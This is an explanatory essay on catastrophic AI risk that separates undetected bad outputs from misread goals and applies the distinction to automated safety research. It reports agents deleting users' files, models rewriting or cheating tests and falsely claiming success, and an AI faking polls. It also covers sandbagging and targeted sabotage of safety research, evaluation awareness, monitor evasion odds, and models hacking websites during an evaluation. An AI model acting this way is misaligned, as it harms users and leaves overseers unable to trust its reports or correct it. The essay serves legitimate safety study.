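# Catastrophic AI risk from undetected bad outputs and from misread goals

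## What can go wrong between a request and its result

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by sending emails, changing code, moving files or placing orders. Most mistakes agents make are small and repairable. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk are concerned with harm on a much larger scale, such as mass deaths, the breakdown of systems on which a whole society depends, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Definitions of catastrophic harm set different thresholds, but they share the idea of harm too widespread or too permanent for a society to repair in the ordinary way.

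A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. The term comes from computer security, where it normally describes an attacker and their options. In AI safety, threat models don't have to include an attacker, because an AI system can do damage even when everyone involved means well. The worry that "AI could cause a pandemic" becomes a threat model once someone specifies who asks the system for what, what the system produces, who relies on the output, and how people then come to harm.

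Many of these accounts depend on one of two failures, both of which can happen in an ordinary office task. People may be unable to tell that the AI's work is bad, or the AI may pursue something other than what they meant.

### One task in five steps

Suppose that a manager with a nearly full shared drive asks an agent to clean up the old files.

1. The manager forms a wish. They want space back, and they want to keep whatever the office may still need.
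2. The manager states the wish: "Clean up the old files." These words are the stated goal, and they leave out half of the wish.
3. The agent interprets the request. "Old" might mean untouched for a year, or replaced by a later version. "Clean up" might mean delete, archive or draw up a list.
4. The agent does the work and reports on it.
5. The manager checks the result and acts on it, for instance by emptying the trash.

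In intent misunderstanding, the agent misinterprets the request and pursues something other than what the person meant. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates test scenarios for agents, contains a case close to the manager's. A user asked a file-management assistant to find old files that looked unused and report which would free the most space, but the assistant deleted files. The tools were simulated, so nobody lost anything. The scenario also included a line suggesting that one batch could go first and the checking could wait, which gave the agent some prompting to delete files but not permission.

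An earlier conversation can also lead an agent to misread a request. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to delete a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saved a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts, which turned an impatient remark about one file into a rule for every later task.

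An agent that is unsure of the request can ask, but asking about everything defeats the purpose of delegation. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures when models act and when they check with the user first. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy up the generated files among their downloads. The agent can reasonably put an automatically created thumbnail in the trash, because the user then has 30 days to get it back, but deleting it permanently may go further than the user wanted. The benchmark pairs scenarios that differ in a single feature, such as whether the action can be undone. Equivalent presentations of the same decision changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. Models also checked with the user less often when carrying out tasks than their judgements of proposed actions had suggested, so an agent's own account of when it would ask is weak evidence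 of what it will do.

Such cases also occur outside tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies the model as a cause in 168. In 130 reports, the action did not match the user's intent. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename; another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. These figures cover only incidents that people reported, so they don't show how often such failures occur per task. The 130 reports also include agents that rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass, which an agent may do without misreading the request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies only the simpler problem of agents overreaching on harmless but incomplete instructions.

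Unformed intent occurs at the first step, when the person has not yet settled what they want. If the manager never considered whether ten-year-old contracts are clutter or records, an agent that deletes them has not misread a decision. In practice, unformed intent can be hard to distinguish from a misread goal. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) reports that an agent given only the instruction "Protect the environment" deleted some of the files in its workspace. A user who typed those words might have had no particular action in mind and would have accepted many responses, but almost certainly not the deletion of their files. The paper attributes the result to confusion over the word "environment" together with the agent's memory of earlier file chores.

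Verification failure occurs at the last step, when people's checks do not reveal that an output is bad by the standard they already hold. Suppose the manager gives a precise order to move to the trash every draft contract that has a signed version. The agent understands the order but moves 400 drafts, four of which have no signed version. The manager picks twenty of the drafts at random, finds a signed version of each, and empties the trash. A random twenty would miss all four about 81% of the time, so this is the likely outcome of a check that many offices would consider diligent. If the manager had found one of the four, the agent's work would have been just as bad, but verification would not have failed.

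A single episode can involve more than one of these failures, and determining which of them the harm depended on requires a separate method.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long drawn a similar distinction, between verification and validation. According to the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American contractor TRW, phrased verification in 1984 as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?"

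Boehm's formal definitions from the same year, which appear in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), are narrower than the slogans. Verification compares the product of each development phase with the requirements from the previous phase, and validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. By that definition, a product could pass validation and still disappoint its users if the requirements were wrong. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, warned students that the terminology was often confusing and conflicting. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, give the definitions that best fit delegated tasks. They define verification as checking that two descriptions, such as a specification and a program, are consistent, and validation as comparing a system with the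 user's actual needs. They call a system "dependable" if it matches its specification and "useful" if it meets its real goals. An agent that deletes every file older than a year, exactly as instructed, is dependable but not useful if the office lease was among those files.

Validation should reveal intent misunderstanding and unformed intent. Verification failure corresponds roughly to verification, the other half of the pair, except that the standard people hold need not be written down. The manager would recognise the loss of a unique contract as a fault even if no specification mentioned it.

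In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) wrote that, in his experience, the trouble with requirements was usually less omission than "ambiguities which look definitive", which allow conflicting readings that come to light only much later. He recommended checking whether each requirement could be tested. "Real-time response to status queries" is too vague to test, but a response within two seconds for one type of query is testable. The manager could likewise replace "old" with "not opened since January 2024". The agent would then have far less room to misread the request, and the manager could check its work in seconds. But a precise, testable request can still be for something the person does not want, as it would be if the manager chose the wrong date.

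When people don't yet know what they want, it is too early to word the request more precisely. Boehm recommended prototypes, rough early versions that help users work out how they want the software to behave. For the file chore, a prototype might be a list of twenty candidates for deletion. On reaching the ninth, the manager discovers that they do care about old contracts. What people want can also change during the work. In an earlier paper in *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) reported that requirements changed by 25% during development on the average project at one IBM organisation. Unformed intent probably accounts for only part of that figure, since Boehm elsewhere lists new regulations and reorganisations among the reasons why requirements change.

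### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How well a person can check a result depends partly on the kind of task. In 2024 Jan Leike, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), placed tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as drawing conclusions from a research paper, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

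Fuzzy tasks, whose criteria are vague, can still be easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture of a street contains a bus. People can tell at a glance, even though hardly anyone could write down a complete rule for what makes a patch of colour a bus. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they argue that AI alignment research is full of such tasks.

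A claim about an output can be clear but hard to check. One example is "This code contains no backdoor". A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives access or changes behaviour when a secret condition holds, and experts shown one would agree that it was there. Finding it is much harder. Pezzè and Young illustrate the limits of testing with a one-line function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It accepts 2^64 different pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If somebody altered the function to return a wrong sum for one secret pair, a billion random tests would have roughly a one in 18 billion chance of hitting that pair.

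A reader would spot the alteration immediately in a one-line function, but reading is less reliable on longer code. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which people had to tell correct from faulty solutions to coding tasks without running them. The experimenters knew the right answers from test cases, but the judges found the task difficult. Criticisms from a second AI model raised the judges' average accuracy, though by too little to rule out chance.

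Checking also has a theoretical limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Pezzè and Young point out that an infallible check for almost any interesting property of program behaviour could be used to decide this, so no such check can exist. Each general method therefore fails on at least one program, but engineers can still prove particular properties of particular programs. They can also replace a hard question with an easier one whose answer is sufficient. For example, it is very hard to establish that the agent removed nothing the office needs, but it takes only a moment to confirm that everything it removed is still in the trash. As long as that remains true, the manager can restore anything removed by mistake.

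Some writers use "fuzzy" for both kinds of difficulty. In *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a task counts as fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but nobody can easily tell whether the work achieved it. On that usage the search for backdoors is fuzzy; on the definition by clear criteria it is crisp. Keeping the clarity of the goal apart from the ease of the check avoids the confusion:

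| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria of success | Does the drive now have 50 gigabytes free? | Does this code contain no backdoor? |
| No clear criteria of success | Is there a bus in this picture? | Which of these files will the office miss in ten years? |

### Why the work is bad

Everything so far applies whatever the agent's motive. The agent that put four unique contracts in the trash may have confused two similar file names, which would be an honest error, meaning bad work without any aim to deceive or harm. Or it may have understood the order and deliberately hidden the contracts among the other drafts, which would be sabotage. The trash folder looks the same in both cases, and the manager's random sample has the same 81% chance of missing all four files.

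An AI's motive starts to matter when the AI can predict how its work will be checked. If the manager always opens the first twenty files on the list, about one in five honest errors scattered through the list will turn up there. A saboteur that knows this will put the contracts further down, where the manager will never find them. But honest errors can also fall where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues, who treat sabotage and undetected error as separate ways for research to fail, note that training on human approval tends to leave in place the mistakes that human reviewers overlook.

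In his talk, Leike distinguished models that merely underperform from models that deceive, for instance by slipping subtle security flaws into code to exploit later. He argued that learning to draw out a model's full ability would also go a long way towards solving deception, because developers could use equally able models to monitor for it. He presented this as a bold claim and invited disagreement. The argument depends partly on bad behaviour being easier to detect than to produce, which may not be true.

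Much of what current models do wrong falls somewhere between honest error and deliberate sabotage. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from April 2026 showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A false report of success is hardly an honest error, but a model that has learned to make its work look good may produce one without any wish to damage the project.

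Harm can also come from misuse, where the person instructing the AI wants the harm. For example, a departing employee asks an agent to destroy the firm's records, and it does. The employee knows what they want, the agent understands the request correctly, and the result passes every check the employee makes.

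## How to tell which failure a threat model depends on

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which step to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing one mistake in the record of the failed run with a correct action and letting the later steps adjust. If the run would then succeed, the mistake was a "decisive error". A run can contain other mistakes, even glaring ones, that made no difference to the outcome.

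The same exercise works on a threat model. Someone goes through the story again with one thing repaired and sees whether people still come to harm. Two repairs are enough to separate verification failure from intent misunderstanding:

1. Would the harm still happen if the AI read the person's wishes perfectly?
2. Would the harm still happen if people checked every output perfectly?

Each imagined repair has to be narrow. In the reading question, the AI fully understands what the person wants but is no more skilled or willing to help. It would therefore still bungle or sabotage work if it did so for reasons other than misunderstanding. In the checking question, people learn of every fault in time and act on what they learn. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, if a bad output would cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, people can't check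 it by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. For an agent that acts directly, the imagined check therefore comes before the action.

The answers combine in four ways:

| Does perfect reading prevent the harm? | Does perfect checking prevent the harm? | The harm depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Verification failure |
| Yes | No | Intent misunderstanding |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

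Automated safety research offers a clear case of verification failure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without trying to sabotage anything, AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. If the agents already understood the assignment, reading the goal better would not prevent the errors, but a perfect check would expose them. Misuse depends on neither failure, as when the departing employee had an agent destroy the firm's records. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that AI aligned with human goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. If such an AI read goals perfectly, it would just be more useful to someone who wants a weapon.

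The office file example also illustrates the other two results. Suppose the manager writes "Delete the old files", the agent takes "old" to mean unopened for a year, and the office lease ends up on the list of deletions. The manager skims the list, misses the lease and approves. The lease would have been saved if the agent had read the manager's goal correctly or if the manager had checked the list carefully, so the loss depends on both failures. The earlier order to delete every file older than a year also covers the lease, which is three years old. A colleague who compares the agent's list with that order line by line finds nothing wrong, so only a better reading of the manager's goal would have saved the lease.

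An AI that produces an unwanted result may seem to have misread what people want even when it understood them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical AI system that helps to plan a city. It gives every neighbourhood the same layout, fabricates polls that show public support, and hides the complaints. The residents get a city they never wanted, but the AI knew that most of them would dislike it, so a perfect reading of their wishes would tell it nothing new. A perfect check of its work would reveal the fake polls, so the harm depends on verification failure.

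### Two standards for a perfect check

The colleague who compared the list with the order confirmed that the work was dependable, in Pezzè and Young's sense, but not that it was useful. Comparing the list with what the manager really wanted would have exposed the lease at once. The checking question can therefore be asked about the stated goal or about what the manager really wanted, and the two versions can have opposite answers for the same event.

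If outputs are checked against what the person really wants, no harmful output can depend on intent misunderstanding alone. A harmful misreading produces something the person doesn't want, which a perfect check would catch, so every such case moves to the "both" row. If outputs are checked against the stated goal instead, a misreading gets through whenever the result fits the words. Some misreadings would fail either check, as when the simulated assistant deleted files after its user had asked for a report.

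The term "real wishes" also needs some limits. Carlsmith discusses a rescuer who must decide whether to get Bob's grandmother out of a fire in a way that kills her. The rescuer can consider what Bob would say if asked, without working out what he would value after ideal reflection. In a modest version of this standard, Bob is told only a few facts about the situation that he may not know. This covers most of the cases people worry about, but not those where the person hasn't formed an intent. If the manager has never decided whether ten-year-old contracts are worth keeping, there is no wish for a checker to compare the deletions with.

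The choice of standard also affects the "neither" row. Suppose the agent deletes the three-year-old lease as ordered. Suppose also that if it had understood that the lease should stay, it would have moved the file to an archive with a faulty script that corrupts it. Perfect reading alone wouldn't save the lease. Perfect checking against the order wouldn't either, because the deletion complies. Testing each repair separately therefore suggests that the loss depends on neither failure, even though making both repairs would have prevented it. Anyone deciding whether a threat model belongs in the "neither" row should also test the two repairs together.

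### An invented example

Made-up numbers show how much depends on the standard. Suppose an AI performs a high-stakes task for which the request is ambiguous. It misreads the request with a probability of 0.02, and the usual check misses this with a probability of 0.1. With a probability of 0.005 it understands the request but does the work badly, and the check misses this with a probability of 0.8. Any bad result that passes the check causes the harm. The total risk per task is

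0.02 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006.

Over 10,000 tasks, the AI misreads 200 requests, and the check catches 180 of them, leaving 20. It also does 50 tasks badly despite understanding them correctly, and the check catches 10 of those, leaving 40, for a total of 60 harmful results. Because the misread requests are ambiguous, the 20 results that come from misreading all fit the wording of the requests.

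| Repair | Harmful results left | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reading | 40 | 33% |
| Perfect check against real wishes | 0 | 100% |
| Perfect check against the stated goal | 20 | 67% |

Perfect reading removes 33% of the risk, and a perfect check against real wishes removes 100%. These shares sum to 133% because the 20 misread results count towards both. Each needed both a misreading and a missed check, so either repair would have prevented it. A perfect check against the stated goal misses those 20 and removes 67% of the risk, so its share and the share for perfect reading sum to 100%.

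(The sum treats 0.005 as a proportion of all tasks. If it applied only to the 98% of requests that the AI reads correctly, the total would fall to 0.00592 and the share for perfect reading to 32%.)

The overlap matters when choosing where to direct effort. Halving the number of misreadings would prevent 10 of the 60 harmful results, and so would halving the rate at which the check misses misreadings. Doing both would prevent 15 rather than 20, because each improvement leaves fewer harmful results for the other to prevent.

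Without the existing check, the same AI would cause 250 harmful results, 200 of them (80%) from misreadings. With the check, misreading is still the more common fault but becomes the smaller risk, because the check catches nine in ten misreadings and only one in five pieces of bad work. Evidence that AI systems often misread requests is therefore not enough to show that misreading carries most of the risk. One also needs to know how many misreadings people catch.

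### First failure and last barrier

If we classify harmful results by the last barrier, meaning the final check that could still have prevented the harm, all of the risk counts as verification failure whatever the numbers are. In the invented example, all 60 harmful results passed the final check, and a better check would have stopped every one of them. If the AI instead misread one request in five and almost never did bad work, every harmful result would still have passed that check.

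Counting this way makes the claim that "most catastrophic risk is verification failure" nearly true by definition. The exceptions are cases where a better check would change nothing, such as misuse or a decision to go ahead with work that everyone knows is faulty.

The alternative is to count each case by its first failure, the earliest step at which something went wrong. In the example, 20 harmful results began with a misreading. In the other 40, the AI understood the request but did bad work, and the check missed it. Verification failure now accounts for 67% of the risk, a substantive claim because it would be false under different facts. If the AI misread 5% of requests instead of 2%, 50 harmful results would begin with a misreading and 40 with bad work, so misreading would account for more of the risk.

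Researchers who trace failures in teams of AI agents often blame the earliest error. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the principal cause, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also labels each run with the earliest step whose error led to the failure. Zhang and colleagues count only an agent's actions as errors, so they never attribute a failure to a badly worded question. In a threat model, the wording can be at fault, since the manager's vague order comes before the agent's misreading. This makes little difference to the choice between the two failures, because whether one blames the manager or the agent, the trouble began with a gap between what the manager wanted and how the agent interpreted it.

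Blaming the earliest error is a convention, and other rules are possible. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the cause of an agent's failure, uses an AI model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step and would have made the run succeed. When several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each one explains the failure. In one example, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the team gives its count at step 19. DeFA attributes the failure to the comparison at step 16. Requiring feasibility would also change some verdicts about threat models, because the two-question test assumes a perfect check that nobody could carry out for some outputs. Under that test, a harm can depend on verification failure even when better checking is not a practical remedy.

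Identifying the first failure can also be hard. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the complete records of 289 runs and marked every step that contributed to the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often for good reasons. If the agents start by writing code, for example, an analyst who expected them to search the web first will mark an error, while another will find the decision acceptable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which an agent retrieves outdated information, a plausible but wrong plan follows, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and an adequate check catches the problem late. It recommends recording the verdict as "unresolved" when the evidence can't separate the possible causes. These researchers had logs of past events, so anyone who estimates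 first-failure shares for catastrophes that haven't happened should expect at least as much disagreement.

A published breakdown of failures can leave the counting rule unclear. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports a breakdown that attributes about 42% of failures in multi-agent systems to specification and system design, about 37% to poor coordination between agents, and about 21% to verification and termination. The shares sum to 100% because they divide up the observed failures. They don't show how many of those failures a perfect final check would have stopped, which could be far more than the 21% attributed to verification and termination.

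### Three published classifications

Shah and colleagues group AI risks by the kind of remedy they need, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without realising it. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single party is at fault. Shah and colleagues stress that the four categories overlap and don't cover every risk.

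This scheme separates sabotage from honest error, which the two-question test groups together as verification failure, and the difference affects the remedy. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to keep severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, except in military uses and in research that produces a dangerous technology nobody recognises as dangerous. If they are right, most catastrophic verification failures will involve an AI that knows something its overseers don't. But they base this expectation on engineering's record in fields where tests work, so it is less well supported for the fuzzy research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, for which no reliable test may exist.

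The DeepMind scheme has no separate category for intent misunderstanding, so two harms can fall into different categories even if perfectly understanding the user would have prevented both. Shah and colleagues count an AI as knowing the reason for a harm if the reason is present in the system or its training, even if the AI couldn't put it into words. If an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the cause lies outside the system. An agent that takes "clean up" to mean "delete" because its training rewarded empty drives would count as misaligned.

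The scheme also measures harm against the developer's intent, while the two questions start from the person who gives the instruction. The "neither" result for misuse therefore holds only if the user does the checking. A perfect check by the developer might stop a weapon that the user wants and would let through.

Shah and colleagues also describe a weaker ideal than the perfect check. Under "informed oversight", people know everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always judge correctly whether to endorse it. That would be enough to rule out misalignment, but it wouldn't help if an AI designed a new compound with destructive properties it hadn't foreseen. A perfect check would reveal those properties. For any threat model that depends on verification failure, it may therefore help to ask whether the harm would still happen if people knew everything the AI knew. If it would,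 they need better knowledge of the world than they can get by learning what the AI knows.

The *Threat Model Literature Review*, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, sorts ten accounts of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI according to how the AI acquired its bad goal. In specification gaming, the training rewards the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. The review assigns five of the accounts to a combination of the two, three to specification gaming alone and two to goal misgeneralisation alone.

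Both causes operate during training, before anyone makes the request with which the two-question test begins. In one account in the review, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature. The agent learns that its reward depends on a sensor reading, and it tampers with the sensor. Such an agent may still have an accurate model of what its owners want, which is a warm room. The harm then depends on verification failure, as it would if the agent had acquired the same goal through misgeneralisation. Developers still need to distinguish the two causes, because better feedback in training addresses the first and may do nothing about the second. But a bad goal from either cause is different from a misread request, so evidence that AI systems acquire bad goals in training isn't by itself evidence of intent misunderstanding.

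One of the ten accounts gets a different label depending on the scheme. In "You get what you measure", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, while people fall behind in devising measures that capture what they care about. The review classifies this as specification gaming. Carlsmith sees it as mainly a case of people wanting work they can't verify. The result of the two-question test again depends on the standard, because the systems pass every check against the measures but fail a check against what people want.

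Carlsmith himself distinguishes two ways people come to trust a piece of work. Output-focused verification examines the work itself, for example by testing whether a solar cell turns sunlight into electricity. Process-focused verification examines where the work came from, for example by noting that a reliable company made the cell. An independent auditor's report on the cell counts as output-focused, but a report by an auditor whom the manufacturer pays and staffs does not, because its reliability depends on the manufacturer's. Most real checks mix the two kinds. Carlsmith's closest example of a purely output-focused check is factoring. If someone claims to have found the two prime factors of a number, anyone can check by multiplying them, no matter who found them.

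For most work, how well a review catches errors depends on whether they are deliberate. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of an employer whose code review catches innocent bugs but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review is adequate only if the employer also has reason to trust the employee. The two-question test ignores this dependence because it treats "perfectly checked" as a single condition. The miss rate of 0.8 in the invented example therefore holds only for a given mix of honest errors and sabotage.

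Carlsmith also describes a danger that no check on outputs removes. An AI scheming for power might withhold good safety research it could do. People with perfect checks would see that the work was mediocre but would still lack the research they needed. If competition left them no time to wait and a catastrophe followed, that catastrophe would depend on neither failure, even though nobody had misused the AI.

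## Research sabotage and undetected research errors

People are in more danger if they accept wrong safety research from an AI than if they get mediocre research, which they can at least recognize as mediocre.

A leading proposal for aligning AI that far exceeds human ability is to let AI agents do a growing share of the research. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a chain of models in which Agent N and a team of human researchers study Agent N's successor, Agent N+1. They combine their results in a safety assessment to estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

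The threat model has five steps:

1. A developer asks Agent N to help find out whether Agent N+1 is safe.
2. Agent N's research makes Agent N+1 look safer than it is.
3. Reviewers find nothing wrong, and the research goes into the safety assessment.
4. The developer concludes that the risk is low and deploys Agent N+1, with access to the company's code, its computers and the next round of research.
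5. Agent N+1, which is in fact dangerous, uses that access to do harm that people can't reverse.

The later steps are the same whether Agent N misled the reviewers on purpose or by mistake. If an honest mistake lets a scheming Agent N+1 through, that agent joins the team assessing Agent N+2 and can sabotage its work. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which the team knows it has found no way to align Agent N+1. The developer can then hold the model back.

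### How an AI could sabotage safety research

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began publishing regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. The February *Risk Report* (2026) covers eight pathways by which a model with powerful access inside an organisation could raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Two involve safety research. The other six are code backdoors, poisoned training data, escape from the company's computers, a hidden copy running inside the company, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of government decisions. Anthropic chose these eight because it expects nearly all of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to involve one of them or something similar.

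Anthropic calls one of the two research pathways diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability throughout safety research. Many small lapses could slow the work or lead it astray, and none of them need look worse than ordinary incompetence. Each lapse is easy to produce, but the model would have to keep making them across a great deal of work without doing noticeably worse on safety research than on other tasks.

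Anthropic's main argument against this pathway is that it found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had goals that would lead it to sandbag often. It rated this as a strong mitigating factor and all the others, including monitoring, as weak. One of the weak factors was that people still took part in every critical piece of safety research, so selective sandbagging would probably make a given experiment take at most four times as long. Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work.

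The other research pathway is targeted sabotage, in which a model reverses important results with a few well-chosen interventions. Anyone who saw one of these interventions would think it clearly wrong, so the model would have to find places where a lapse matters a lot and nobody is likely to look. Anthropic rated both motive and monitoring as moderate protections against this. It argued that catching even a small percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because one clear case would prompt a search for the rest, and people could undo most of the harm if they found it reasonably quickly.

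That argument depends on how many attempts the model makes and whether the monitors' misses are independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitors catch each attempt with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others. A model that makes 50 attempts will get caught at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, compared with 5% for a model that makes a single attempt. But if the monitors have a blind spot and all 50 attempts fall into it, the model is no more likely to get caught on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

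### Whether models sabotage research, and whether anyone would notice

Current models don't seem to sabotage safety research unprompted. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models, acting as research agents in a simulated AI company, opportunities to do so. They found no unprompted sabotage. This is some evidence of good behaviour, but a model could have behaved well because it recognised the test.

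People can also catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an exercise in which a human auditor, helped by an automated one, examined five models and correctly identified the three saboteurs. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of those three and below 50% for the two benign models, which is only weak assurance that the benign models were safe.

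In a Redwood Research study, human auditors rarely identified careful sabotage in safety research projects and could barely tell the sabotaged projects from the honest ones (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, November 2026).

These results suggest that the risk depends mostly on whether models want to sabotage research. If they don't, weak auditing does little damage, but if a skilled enough model does, developers shouldn't count on auditors to catch it.

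### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It gave four reasons. From its experience with earlier models and the training process, it had little cause to expect the model to have dangerous goals. Its alignment assessment, a large set of tests of the model's behaviour and motives, found none. Anthropic judged that the model couldn't have deceived the assessment. And the model was poor at reasoning without writing its thoughts down and at finishing long, complex tasks unaided.

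METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a separate report with nearly the same content. It agreed with the rating but objected to parts of the reasoning. Its main worry was evaluation awareness, where a model can tell when it is being tested and may behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

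METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came only after the model's release, so a developer can't rely on this kind of evidence when deciding whether to deploy a model that might do irreversible harm.

The ratings then rose slightly. In an April risk update, Anthropic still called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for its earlier models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, rated the risk "low" in its summary until Anthropic (2026) corrected this in June to "very low", to match the main text. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk "low". It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which the company uses heavily for coding, agentic work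 and data generation, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised the rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had left it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The blogger thezvi describes these incidents in *Anthropic Risk Report*. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Thezvi thinks this undercuts a central assumption of the August report, that the company would notice if its models misbehaved seriously.

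The August report depends heavily on that assumption. Anthropic divides the risk into types of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as the product of three factors: how likely it is to occur, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. It then argues in eight claims that the total risk is low. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving traces. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. A model that could hide its reasoning could pass the alignment assessment and get past the monitors, so the estimated likelihood and the estimated effect of the safeguards would both be wrong.

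Outside reviewers have had uneven access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the text of the August report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR had much more evidence for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a related danger, that AI will speed up research and development (R&D) faster than people can manage. METR concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for this danger. Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

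In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to unpublished data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. This also bears on sabotage, because the February case relied on people taking part in all the critical research.

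Between February and August, Anthropic also narrowed what it was rating. In February it counted honest mistakes in high-stakes situations as a way for a model to cause disaster, and its definition of sabotage included "inadvertently" altering the results of safety research. The August threat model leaves out honest mistakes, an omission that thezvi points out and considers serious. A "low" rating for misalignment therefore doesn't cover the risk that a well-meaning AI gets the safety research wrong.

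### Evidence that stands in for the real thing

Bowkis and colleagues take up that question, leaving scheming agents aside. (The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further and considers unintended errors in safety research the likeliest route to disaster.)

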